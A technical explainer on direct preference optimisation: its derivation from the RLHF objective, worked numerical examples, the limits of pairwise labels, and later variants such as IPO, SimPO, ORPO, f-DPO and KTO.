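# Preference optimisation with added constraints and objectives: direct preference optimisation beyond pairwise comparisons

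## What does direct preference optimisation train a model to do?

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) fine-tunes a language model on pairs of responses in which an annotator has marked the better one. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced it as a simpler way to achieve the goal of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), then the standard way to make models follow instructions and avoid harmful answers. RLHF trains a second network to score responses, then trains the language model by trial and error to produce responses that score highly. DPO replaces both the scoring network and the trial and error with a single loss function, computed on a fixed set of pairs.

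Developers still use DPO, mostly as one stage among several. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes an open model trained in five stages after pretraining. DPO is the fourth, following two rounds of supervised fine-tuning and one of reinforcement learning. In *Lecture 6* of a course on RLHF, Lambert lists Olmo 3, SmolLM 3 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3, which used a DPO hybrid, among the open models of 2025 that relied on the method.

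However, a preference pair holds too little information to specify a limit on harm, a target reading level or a logical rule. Much of the research since 2023 has looked for ways to add such requirements. Where they can be added depends on how DPO works, so this section begins with its derivation.

### Policies, preferences and rewards

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one) given the text so far. Multiplying the probabilities of a response's tokens gives the probability of the whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$. The model therefore defines a probability distribution over responses, written $\pi(y \mid x)$, which researchers call a *policy*, a term from reinforcement learning. The products are tiny, so researchers usually work with their natural logarithms. For example, a response of fifty tokens, each with a probability of about 37 per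 cent, has a log-probability of about −50.

Before using any preferences, developers usually train the pretrained model to reproduce good example answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning. The policy starts as this fine-tuned model. Developers also keep a frozen copy of it, the *reference model* $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, to compare the policy against.

Annotators, who may be people or a stronger language model, then compare pairs of responses to the same prompt and choose one from each pair. In the experiments in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (2014), comparisons gave more accurate estimates than scores whenever the comparisons' noise was low enough, even though a comparison yields a single bit and a rating scale can have a hundred possible values.

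To turn choices into numbers, both RLHF and DPO rely on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It supposes that every response has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$ and that annotators choose the preferred response $y^+$ over the dispreferred response $y^-$ with probability

$$P(y^+ \succ y^- \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

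If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50 per cent chance of being preferred. A response whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73 per cent chance, and one whose reward is higher by 2 has an 88 per cent chance. Because only the difference matters, adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change the probabilities, and the derivation of DPO depends on this.

The last ingredient is a measure of how far the policy has moved from the reference model. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, over responses that the policy itself gives, of the log of the ratio between the two probabilities:

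$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right].$$

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. It is only 0.69 for a policy that simply stops giving half of the reference model's output, by probability, but very large for a policy that often gives responses the reference model would almost never give.

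RLHF combines these pieces in one objective:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The policy should earn a high reward, and the coefficient $\beta$ (beta) sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference model. The penalty matters because the reward network is fitted to annotators' choices and is reliable only for responses similar to those it was trained on. Rafailov and colleagues add that the penalty keeps the output varied. In the classic procedure, developers fit the reward network with the Bradley–Terry model, then maximise the objective with a reinforcement learning algorithm, typically proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which samples new responses from the policy throughout training. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2024) report in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* that this procedure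 requires holding four models in memory at once, while DPO requires two.

### From the objective to a loss

The RLHF objective has an exact solution, provided the policy may be any probability distribution at all. Take one prompt, write the KL term out, divide by $-\beta$ and turn the maximisation into a minimisation:

$$\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{w(y \mid x)}\right], \qquad w(y \mid x) = e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x).$$

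This would be a KL divergence if the denominator were a probability distribution, but its values do not sum to one. Dividing them by their sum, $Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, repairs that. The correction adds only a term $-\log Z(x)$, which does not depend on the policy. What remains is a true KL divergence, and its minimum lies where the two distributions coincide:

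$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

So the best policy is the reference model with each response reweighted by the exponential of its reward divided by beta. With beta at 0.1, a reward advantage of 0.5 multiplies a response's odds over another by $e^5$, or about 148.

As a recipe this is useless, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about $10^{470}$ responses of length one hundred. Rafailov and colleagues get round the sum by solving the equation for the reward instead:

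$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi^{*}(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big] + \beta \log Z(x).$$

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, describes this as reading the theorem in reverse: any policy optimal for some reward determines that reward, up to a constant for each prompt. The first term on the right is the *implicit reward*.

Now put this expression into the Bradley–Terry model. That model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and $\beta \log Z(x)$ is the same in both, so it cancels. The sum nobody could compute is gone. What is left can be written with a single quantity, the *log-ratio gap*:

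$$\Delta = \log \frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}.$$

The gap measures how much more the policy favours the preferred response over the dispreferred one than the reference model does. Under the optimal policy, annotators choose $y^+$ with probability $\sigma(\beta\Delta)$. Training then means adjusting the policy to make the annotators' actual choices as likely as possible, which is the same as minimising

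$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma(\beta \Delta)\big]$$

over the pairs in the dataset.

This is the loss of an ordinary two-way classifier. Taken literally, DPO trains a model to predict which response annotators chose, using only how the policy's probabilities for the responses differ from the reference model's. Better behaviour is meant to follow because the policy can only improve its predictions by shifting probability between responses. Leaving out the reference model would change the meaning of the loss, which, as *From Approximation to Emergence* points out, could then give credit for responses that were already likely before training.

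The equivalence between DPO and RLHF assumes that the policy can be any distribution over responses. A real network has far fewer parameters than there are responses, so raising the probability of one response also changes the probabilities of others. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, prove that DPO then finds the nearest reward function that the network can express, where "nearest" depends on how often each pair of responses appears in the data. Their smallest example has three responses and a policy with one parameter, built so that raising the probability of the second-best response must lower that of the best. If most of the labels compare the second-best response with the worst, DPO raises the probability of the second-best, and the average reward ends up below its starting point. This happens even though the labels are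 plentiful and follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly. The example is constructed, but it shows that the equivalence with RLHF is not guaranteed for a particular network.

### The gradient, and a worked example

Each training step moves the parameters $\theta$ against the gradient of the loss, which is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma(-\beta\Delta)\,\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi(y^+ \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi(y^- \mid x)\big)\Big].$$

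The bracket on the right raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the dispreferred response. The factor $\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$ is a weight between 0 and 1 that scales the pair's update. It equals the probability of the wrong choice under the current implicit rewards, and Lambert's lecture labels it "how wrong". A pair that the policy already orders correctly by a wide margin therefore contributes little. Rafailov and colleagues found that the weight is essential in practice, because a naive version without it could make the model degenerate.

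Suppose beta is 0.1, and take one pair for which the two models give these log-probabilities:

| | Reference model | Policy | Policy minus reference | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred response | −50 | −49 | +1 | +0.1 |
| Dispreferred response | −48 | −52 | −4 | −0.4 |

The log-ratio gap is 1 − (−4) = 5. Multiplying it by beta gives 0.5, and $\sigma(0.5)$ is 0.622, so the policy implies a 62 per cent probability that annotators choose the preferred response. The loss is −log 0.622, or about 0.474, and the gradient weight is about 0.378. At the start of training, when the policy and reference model are the same, every pair has a gap of 0, a loss of 0.693 and a weight of 0.5, so this pair's weight has fallen by about a quarter. The weight would be 0.88 if the policy had moved the wrong way, to a gap of −20, and 0.018 at a gap of 40.

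In this example, the reference model favours the dispreferred response by 2 units of log-probability. If training had narrowed this gap only to 1, the loss would already have fallen to 0.644, but the policy would still give the dispreferred response the higher probability. In *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use such cases to argue that DPO rewards improvement relative to the reference model, and that it is equivalent to RLHF only if the RLHF-optimal policy gives the preferred response the higher probability.

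The observation is right, but the conclusion seems too strong. The substitution in the derivation is valid whichever response the optimal policy favours, and with unlimited Bradley–Terry labels and a fully flexible policy, DPO and RLHF reach the same optimal policy. The condition identifies when that policy still favours the dispreferred response. For the pair above, it does so unless the true reward difference exceeds 0.2, which corresponds to annotators choosing the preferred response about 55 per cent of the time. Guaranteeing that the preferred response is more probable therefore requires more than the RLHF objective.

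A larger beta keeps the policy closer to the reference model. To predict a 90 per cent preference, the policy needs $\beta\Delta$ of about 2.2, which requires a gap $\Delta$ of 22 at a beta of 0.1 but only 4.4 at 0.5. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarisation. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) shows that beta is the KL coefficient divided by the assumed noisiness of the annotators, which the usual derivation implicitly sets to 1. A developer who lowers beta may therefore be giving the policy more freedom or assuming noisier annotators, and the loss is the same either way.

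Rafailov and colleagues first tested DPO in small experiments, training models of up to 6 billion parameters on film-review sentiment, summaries of Reddit posts and single-turn dialogue. With OpenAI's GPT-4 as judge, DPO's summaries beat human-written reference summaries about 61 per cent of the time, against 57 per cent for PPO. These results made the method popular, though Lambert notes that later comparisons tend to put reinforcement learning slightly ahead.

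### What a pair cannot express

Most obviously, a pairwise comparison omits how much better one response is than the other. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) imagine two candidate models. One corrects a dangerous medical error on a single prompt, an improvement worth 100 units. The other improves spelling and style on two prompts, worth 0.2 units each. The second model wins two comparisons to one. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no algorithm given only such comparisons can always pick the best available model, because the same labels can arise whichever model is better.

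The Bradley–Terry model infers the size of a preference from its frequency, so a response that 90 per cent of annotators choose should have a much higher reward than the alternative. Whitfill and Slocum raise two good objections to this inference. Nearly everyone would choose text without a spelling mistake, and nearly everyone would choose safe medical advice, so the frequencies match even though the medical choice matters more. Real datasets also usually hold only one label per pair, which is not enough to distinguish 90 per cent agreement from 55. Training still makes trade-offs between prompts without this information. In a DPO run that Whitfill and Slocum tracked on a hundred validation examples, the average loss fell, but 27 per cent of the prompts finished with a higher loss than they started with.

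More data would not fix this. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, treat fine-tuning as a choice of which existing capability to apply to which query, and compare that choice to an election with the queries as voters. A strategy that is never the best on any single query can still be the most useful overall, but it tends to lose when the data contain only rankings. They show that even with unlimited, noiseless comparisons, there is always some measure of usefulness on which the trained model falls short of the best achievable one by a factor that grows at least with the square root of the number of capabilities. This worst-case result rules out a general guarantee but doesn't establish how much is lost on ordinary tasks.

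Preference comparisons also don't record absolute quality. If both responses to a question about medicines recommend an overdose, annotators can still choose the clearer one, and DPO will raise its probability relative to the other's. Similarly, the loss doesn't change if the log-probabilities of both responses shift by the same amount. In the worked example, policy log-probabilities of −53 and −56 would give the same gap, loss and weight as −49 and −52, even though the preferred response would be less likely than before training.

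Preference pairs cannot express a limit or a rule, however many are collected. A limit such as "at most one response in a thousand may contain a dangerous instruction" applies to the policy's output as a whole. A rule such as "never recommend two drugs that interact" applies to every response the policy could give, including those that no annotator has seen. Pairs can supply examples in which the compliant response won, and the policy may generalise from them, but the loss has no term for a threshold or for whether the policy has met it.

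Some goals are also missing from the labels. For example, annotators who judge accuracy don't record reading level. If the more accurate responses are harder to read, the policy will learn to write difficult prose, and the labels can't be used to separate accuracy from difficulty.

### Where more structure can enter

The derivation went from an optimisation problem to a loss, and then to a dataset. A constraint or objective can be added at each of these stages, and what it can guarantee depends heavily on the stage.

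The *data* are the easiest part to change. Whitfill and Slocum asked annotators how much they would pay to move from one response to the other, and collected more than 25,000 such judgments. Annotators reported that this took 6 to 10 per cent longer than a plain choice. A policy trained on the amounts predicted held-out amounts with 56 per cent less squared error than one trained on choices alone. Part of that advantage comes from testing on the same kind of label used in training, but the result shows that the amounts are more than noise. Richer labels like these need a loss that can use them, whereas other changes to the data, such as choosing which pairs to include, leave the DPO loss unchanged. A rule introduced only through the choice of pairs affects new responses only as far as the policy generalises from those pairs.

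A developer can add a term to the *loss* or move a target within it. The simplest change is a margin, a number subtracted inside the sigmoid so that the two responses in a pair must be further apart before the pair's gradient fades. With a margin of 1, the loss in the worked example rises from 0.474 to 0.974, and the gradient weight from 0.378 to 0.622. The policy and label are unchanged, but the loss now treats the pair as badly ordered. Adding a term for an auxiliary objective, such as a score for reading level, also changes what training optimises. Such additions are flexible and easy to make, but the new loss may no longer correspond to any stated problem, in which case it is hard to say what the trained policy is optimal for. The other terms can also always outweigh a goal that enters as one weighted term among several.

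Changing the *optimisation problem* means adding a requirement to the RLHF objective, for instance that the expected cost, a separate score for harm, stay below a limit. This changes the optimal policy, so the loss has to be derived again from the new objective. Yang and colleagues take this approach when they add a constraint meant to make the optimal policy favour the preferred response. Only this approach imposes an actual limit, which the exact solution satisfies by definition. The guarantee applies to the trained network only as far as the optimisation succeeds, the cost scores are right and the network can represent the solution.

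Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, divide the field differently, into data strategy, learning framework, constraint mechanism and model property. Their "constraint mechanism" category includes the choice of divergence used to keep the policy close to the reference model. This restrains how far the policy moves, but a policy can stay very close to the reference model and still exceed every limit on harm that the reference model already exceeded.

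## How do the generalisations of DPO change the loss?

The DPO loss applies the function $-\log\sigma$ to beta times the log-ratio gap. Most of its successors change either the function, which alters how hard training pushes on a pair as its gap grows, or its input, which alters what the gap measures. The new input may, for instance, leave out the reference model or divide by the length of each response. f-DPO and KTO change earlier parts of the derivation. f-DPO replaces the KL penalty, and KTO replaces the pairs with single responses marked good or bad.

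### The function applied to the gap

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, write the first group of methods as a single family:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(\beta\Delta)\big].$$

Here $\ell$ is a convex function that slopes downwards at zero, so training begins by widening the gap in favour of the preferred response. A reward model fitted to pairs is a binary classifier, and the substitution that produced DPO turns any binary classification loss into a loss on the policy. The logistic loss $\log(1+e^{-z})$ gives DPO, the hinge loss $\max(0, 1-z)$ used in support vector machines gives the core of sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC), and the squared loss $(z-1)^2$ gives identity preference optimisation (IPO).

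DPO's equivalence with RLHF holds for the whole family of losses. Tang and colleagues prove that the policy that minimises any of these losses is also the RLHF optimum for the reward function that minimises the same loss on reward differences. That reward function depends on $\ell$, so different losses can give different reward functions for the same pairs.

The functions differ most where the gap is already large. The table shows how strongly each loss pushes the gap upwards (the negative of its slope), with beta set to 0.1 as in the earlier worked example. The losses have different scales, so only the signs and zeros can be compared between columns.

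| Log-ratio gap | DPO (logistic) | Hinge | IPO (squared) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.050 | 0.1 | 10 |
| 5 | 0.038 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 7 | 0.033 | 0.1 | −4 |
| 12 | 0.023 | 0 | −14 |

The pair in the worked example has a gap of 5, which is exactly IPO's target of $1/(2\beta)$, so IPO leaves it alone. DPO still pushes with three-quarters of its initial force. At a gap of 7, IPO pushes back towards 5. The hinge loss pushes steadily until the gap reaches 10 and then stops, while DPO's push fades but never reaches zero. (Tang and colleagues' form of the squared loss puts the target at $1/\beta$, so their beta is twice the one used here.)

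### Why IPO drops the Bradley–Terry model

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, designed IPO to fix a weakness they found in DPO. They begin with an objective that contains preference probabilities and no rewards:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\; y'\sim\mu}\big[\Psi\big(P(y \succ y')\big)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

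where $\mu$ is the distribution that supplied the responses in the dataset and $\Psi$ is any non-decreasing function. Suppose $\Psi$ is the log odds, $\log\frac{q}{1-q}$. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log odds that $y$ beats $y'$ are exactly $r(y)-r(y')$, and averaging over $y'$ leaves $r(y)$ minus a constant. RLHF and DPO therefore maximise the log odds of winning.

Log odds have no upper limit. Raising a response's chance of winning from 50 to 60 per cent adds 0.41 to its log odds, but raising it from 99 to 99.9 per cent adds 2.3. If annotators always choose one response over another, no finite difference in reward fits their choices, and the optimal DPO policy gives the dispreferred response a probability of zero, however large beta is. When each pair has only one label, a response that 80 per cent of annotators would choose can easily appear to be preferred 100 per cent of the time.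 Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that ordinary RLHF is less affected because its reward network underfits such labels, which keeps the rewards finite.

IPO sets $\Psi(q) = q$, so the policy maximises the plain probability of winning. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) describes this as the RLHF objective with a different reward, a response's average chance of beating a rival. This reward lies between 0 and 1, so the KL penalty is always balanced against a finite quantity. The same algebra as for DPO shows that the optimal log-ratio gap between two responses is the difference between their rewards divided by beta, so the gap can't exceed 10 when beta is 0.1.

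The average chances of winning are unknown, but Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that single labels can stand in for them. Each pair enters the calculation twice. In one order the label is 1 and the target for the gap is $1/\beta$; in the reverse order the label is 0 and the target is 0. The value that minimises the sum of the two squared errors lies halfway between the targets, which gives

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\Delta - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2\right].$$

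If the reference model gives two responses equally often and annotators always prefer one of them, DPO's optimum gives the preferred response every time, at any beta. IPO's optimum gives it 99.3 per cent of the time at a beta of 0.1 and 62 per cent at a beta of 1. Beta therefore affects the optimum under IPO, though at 0.1 the practical difference from DPO is small.

IPO also doesn't require a single ranking of responses. In one example, three responses beat each other in a cycle, and a fourth beats each of them 75 per cent of the time. At a beta of 0.1, IPO favoured the fourth response. DPO favoured a response that loses to two of the others but beats the remaining one 99 per cent of the time, because that near-certain win outweighs the two losses in log odds.

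Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested only toy problems with three or four possible responses, trained for 18,000 steps. Language models, by contrast, share parameters across prompts, and their training usually stops long before convergence. Tang and colleagues judge that the logistic loss behaves reasonably well in practice. IPO has still kept its theoretical appeal. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) builds on IPO because its preferences are bounded and may be cyclic, and *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning* (2025) extends it to problems with explicit constraints.

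IPO keeps the model close to the reference model only in a limited sense. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that its loss, like DPO's, restrains the ratio between the probabilities of the two responses, but not how far either probability moves. Like DPO, IPO can leave a pair in the wrong order. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves that this happens even at zero loss whenever the reference model favours the dispreferred response by more than the target margin.

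### How much the choice of function matters

Early in training, when gaps are small, the smooth members of the family are nearly interchangeable. Tang and colleagues expand the loss around a gap of zero:

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(\beta\Delta)] \approx \ell(0) + \ell'(0)\,\beta\,\mathbb{E}[\Delta] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\ell''(0)\,\beta^2\,\mathbb{E}[\Delta^2].$$

The linear term widens the gaps, and the squared term keeps them near zero. Their relative strength depends on the ratio of $\ell''(0)$ to $\ell'(0)$, ignoring sign. This ratio is 1 for the squared loss and 1/2 for DPO's logistic loss, so DPO regularises the policy about half as strongly at the same beta. Comparing two losses at equal beta therefore mostly compares two strengths of regularisation.

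The expansion also shows how every loss in the family differs from the RLHF objective. The squared term averages over responses in the dataset, whereas the KL divergence averages over the policy's own responses. A policy can therefore keep its gaps small on the dataset while moving away from the reference model on other responses. On a summarisation task, Tang and colleagues found that the two measures moved together while the policy was near the reference model. The KL divergence ranged from about 0.3 to 30 as the squared term ranged from about 0.03 to 3. The two were much less closely related when beta was small.

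They then compared six functions across a range of betas, using an 11-billion-parameter preference model as the judge. For each function, quality first rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point. The peaks were similar in height and occurred at similar KL divergences. The squared loss peaked at a beta of around 1 and most of the others at around 10. This is good evidence that, at least for summarisation, tuning beta matters more than choosing between these functions.

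### The quantity: SimPO and ORPO

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, keep DPO's logistic function but replace the log-ratio gap. Their simple preference optimisation compares the average log-probability per token under the policy alone:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y^+|}\log\pi(y^+\mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y^-|}\log\pi(y^-\mid x) - \gamma\right)\right],$$

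where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in a response and $\gamma$ is a fixed margin. With no reference model in the formula, beta is no longer a KL coefficient. It only scales the difference, and Meng and colleagues recommend values of 2 to 2.5, with a margin between 0.5 and 1.5.

In the worked example, the policy gives the preferred response a log-probability of −49 and the dispreferred response −52. If they are 50 and 65 tokens long, their average log-probabilities per token are −0.98 and −0.80, so SimPO ranks the dispreferred response higher, even though the preferred response is more probable as a whole. With beta at 2 and the margin at 1, the gradient weight is 0.80, compared with 0.38 under DPO.

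Meng and colleagues argue that the average log-probability is the better quantity because it approximates the quantity that guides generation. In almost half of the training pairs that the implicit reward ordered correctly after DPO training, the preferred response had a lower average log-probability than the rejected one. The argument applies better to beam search, which can rank candidate responses by their averages, than to ordinary sampling, which draws one token at a time and never compares whole responses.

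The case for dividing by length is stronger. Longer responses have lower total log-probabilities because they contain more tokens, so without a reference model, training has to inflate the probability of long sequences whenever the preferred response is longer. When Meng and colleagues removed the division, the model produced long, repetitive text. The rank correlation between average log-probability and length was 0.82 without the division, 0.59 for DPO and 0.34 for SimPO. DPO gets some of the benefit from its reference model, whose log-probabilities also fall with length and partly cancel the effect.

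SimPO does not explicitly limit how far the policy moves. Meng and colleagues rely on a low learning rate, varied data and the tendency of pretrained models to retain what they have learned. The measured KL divergence stayed fairly small in their runs, but they warn that a policy could in principle reach a low loss while its output degenerates. Increasing the margin carries a similar risk. As the margin grew, the ranking of held-out pairs kept improving after the quality of the model's responses had begun to fall. SimPO training took about 20 per cent less time and used about 10 per cent less memory than a standard DPO implementation, although DPO can match the memory saving by running the reference model separately.

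Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO), from Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, removes the separate supervised stage as well as the reference model. Hong and colleagues had fine-tuned a small model on preferred responses only, and the probability of the dispreferred responses rose alongside. Their loss therefore adds a penalty to ordinary supervised training. With $p(y)$ as the exponential of the average log-probability per token,

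$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[-\log p(y^+) - \lambda\log\sigma\left(\log\frac{p(y^+)}{1-p(y^+)} - \log\frac{p(y^-)}{1-p(y^-)}\right)\right].$$

The first term trains the model to imitate the preferred response, and the second increases the difference in log odds between the preferred and dispreferred responses. For the pair above, $p$ is 0.375 for the preferred response and 0.449 for the dispreferred one. The difference in log odds is −0.31, which gives the second term a gradient weight of 0.58 before multiplication by $\lambda$. Hong and colleagues set $\lambda$ between 0.1 and 0.25 for their larger models. Using odds also multiplies each response's gradient by $1/(1-p)$, which is 1.6 at a $p$ of 0.375 and 10 at 0.9, so the second term acts most strongly on text to which the model already assigns high probability.

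Unlike DPO, ORPO assumes that the preferred response is good enough to copy, because its loss includes an imitation term. *RainbowPO* (2024) treats this term as regularisation that partly replaces the reference model, but the term keeps the policy close to the preferred responses in the dataset rather than to the model's earlier behaviour.

The choices of function and quantity are largely independent, so the methods fit into a grid. The table adds two methods that Meng and colleagues used as baselines, contrastive preference optimisation and RRHF (rank responses to align human feedback). The original SLiC-HF also left out the reference model, but Tang and colleagues' version restores it.

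| Function | Gap relative to the reference model | Total log-probability, no reference | Average per token, no reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | DPO | Contrastive preference optimisation* | SimPO; ORPO* (on log odds) |
| Hinge | SLiC, in Tang and colleagues' form | SLiC-HF* | RRHF* |
| Squared | IPO | – | – |

\* Also includes a supervised term on the preferred response.

### Replacing the KL penalty

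The methods that keep a reference model also keep the KL divergence from the RLHF objective. The usual form, often called reverse KL, adds only a small penalty when the policy stops giving some of the reference model's responses. Forward KL swaps the two distributions, and its penalty is infinite if the policy gives zero probability to any response the reference model can give, so a policy trained with it should keep more variety.

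Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Reverse KL*, ask which penalties allow a DPO-style loss. They consider the f-divergences, a broad class of the form

$$D_f(\pi, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[f(u(y))\big], \qquad u(y) = \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)},$$

where $f$ is convex and $f(1)=0$. Reverse KL has $f(u)=u\log u$, and forward KL has $f(u)=-\log u$.

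DPO worked because the term nobody could compute was the same for both responses and cancelled. To see when this still happens, write the optimisation problem with its two side conditions: the probabilities must sum to one, and none may be negative. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta f'(u(y)) + \lambda(x) - \alpha(y).$$

The multiplier $\lambda(x)$, which makes the probabilities sum to one, is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels. The multiplier $\alpha(y)$, which keeps the probabilities non-negative, differs between responses and would not cancel. But $\alpha(y)$ is zero whenever the optimal policy gives $y$ a positive probability, so it can matter only if the optimal policy gives some response zero probability.

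The optimal policy never gives a response zero probability if the slope $f'$ falls to minus infinity as $u$ approaches zero, because lowering the probability all the way to zero would then raise the penalty by more than any gain in reward could offset. Wang and colleagues require $f'$ to be invertible and undefined at zero, and the reference model to give every response a positive probability. Forward KL, reverse KL, the Jensen–Shannon divergence and the alpha-divergences between the two KLs all qualify. The chi-squared divergence does not, because its slope at zero is finite, and total variation fails because its slope is a step function. Liu and colleagues describe later work that nevertheless uses chi-squared as a stronger restraint than KL. Adding a reverse KL term to chi-squared restores the condition, since the slope then contains $\log u$.

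Where the condition holds, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{f\text{-DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta f'(u(y^+)) - \beta f'(u(y^-))\big)\Big].$$

This generalisation keeps the Bradley–Terry model and changes only the measure of distance from the reference policy. In the worked example, the policy has multiplied the preferred response's probability by 2.7 and the dispreferred response's by 0.018. Reverse KL turns these ratios into a reward difference of 0.5, Jensen–Shannon into 0.37 and forward KL into 5.4. Under forward KL the pair counts as almost perfectly learned, with a gradient weight of 0.004, because forward KL penalises such a deep cut so heavily that it would be optimal only if the response were far worse. Training therefore does little to lower that response's probability further.

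In Wang and colleagues' main test, on a dialogue dataset with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, the choice of divergence controlled the diversity of outputs, but no option increased it much without a large loss of accuracy. Reverse KL reached 67.2 per cent preference accuracy with an output entropy of 12.25. Forward KL raised the entropy to 13.01, but its accuracy was only 54.3 per cent, not far above chance. Jensen–Shannon was only 0.4 points less accurate than reverse KL, but its entropy was barely higher, at 12.31.

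### Replacing the pairs

Many products collect a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a single response, which none of the losses above can use. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, designed Kahneman–Tversky optimisation for such data. Write $\rho$ for the log of the ratio between the policy's and the reference model's probability for one response. The loss is $\mathbb{E}[\lambda_y - v]$, with

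$$v = \begin{cases}\lambda_D\,\sigma\big(\beta(\rho - z_0)\big) & \text{if the response is marked good,}\\ \lambda_U\,\sigma\big(\beta(z_0 - \rho)\big) & \text{if it is marked bad.}\end{cases}$$

The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ set the importance of good and bad examples, and $\lambda_y$ is whichever applies. The reference point $z_0$ takes the place of the missing second response. In theory it is the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model, which is also the average of $\rho$ over the policy's own responses. A good response should therefore gain more probability than the policy's typical response has. If training raises the probability of every response in the data, $z_0$ rises too and the loss doesn't improve.

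Sampling from the policy to compute $z_0$ would be slow, so Ethayarajh and colleagues match each prompt in a batch with the response to another prompt, average the log ratios and replace a negative result with zero. They acknowledge that this estimate is biased, but removing $z_0$ lowered one model's score on a set of school mathematics problems from 53.5 to 49.5 per cent.

KTO is named after Kahneman and Tversky, whose prospect theory describes how people judge gains and losses from a reference point. The method follows the theory only loosely, because Ethayarajh and colleagues replaced the original value function with a sigmoid for numerical stability and, by default, weight gains and losses equally, whereas the theory gives losses more weight.

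The more important effect of KTO's sigmoid is to shrink the gradient weight when $\rho$ is far above or below the reference point, whereas DPO's weight approaches its maximum as a pair becomes more badly misordered. At a beta of 0.1, a response marked good with a $\rho$ 60 below the reference point receives about 1 per cent of the maximum gradient. This protects the policy from mislabelled examples, but also prevents it from learning from difficult examples that are correctly labelled. Ethayarajh and colleagues therefore recommend DPO for pairs with little noise and few contradictions, and KTO for noisier pairs or for single labels.

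*KTO: Model Alignment as Prospect Theoretic Optimization* also proves that when annotators disagree, DPO's optimal policy can still favour the minority's choice, whereas a KTO update with equal weights raises the probability of the majority's choice relative to the minority's. This result favours KTO less than it seems to, because it compares DPO's final policy with the direction of a KTO update. DPO also raises the odds of the majority's choice over the minority's, relative to the reference model. With 60 per cent agreement and a beta of 0.1, it multiplies those odds by about 58, so the minority's choice stays more likely only if the reference model favoured it by a larger factor.

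### Which changes add information?

SLiC, IPO, SimPO, ORPO and f-DPO all learn from the same data as DPO, where each record contains a prompt, two responses and one choice between them. They cannot recover how strong a preference was from this data, so each makes an assumption about it. For example, IPO's target and SimPO's margin are the same for every pair, however trivial or serious the difference between the responses. SimPO also uses response length, which DPO doesn't use explicitly, but length gives no further information about what the annotator wanted.

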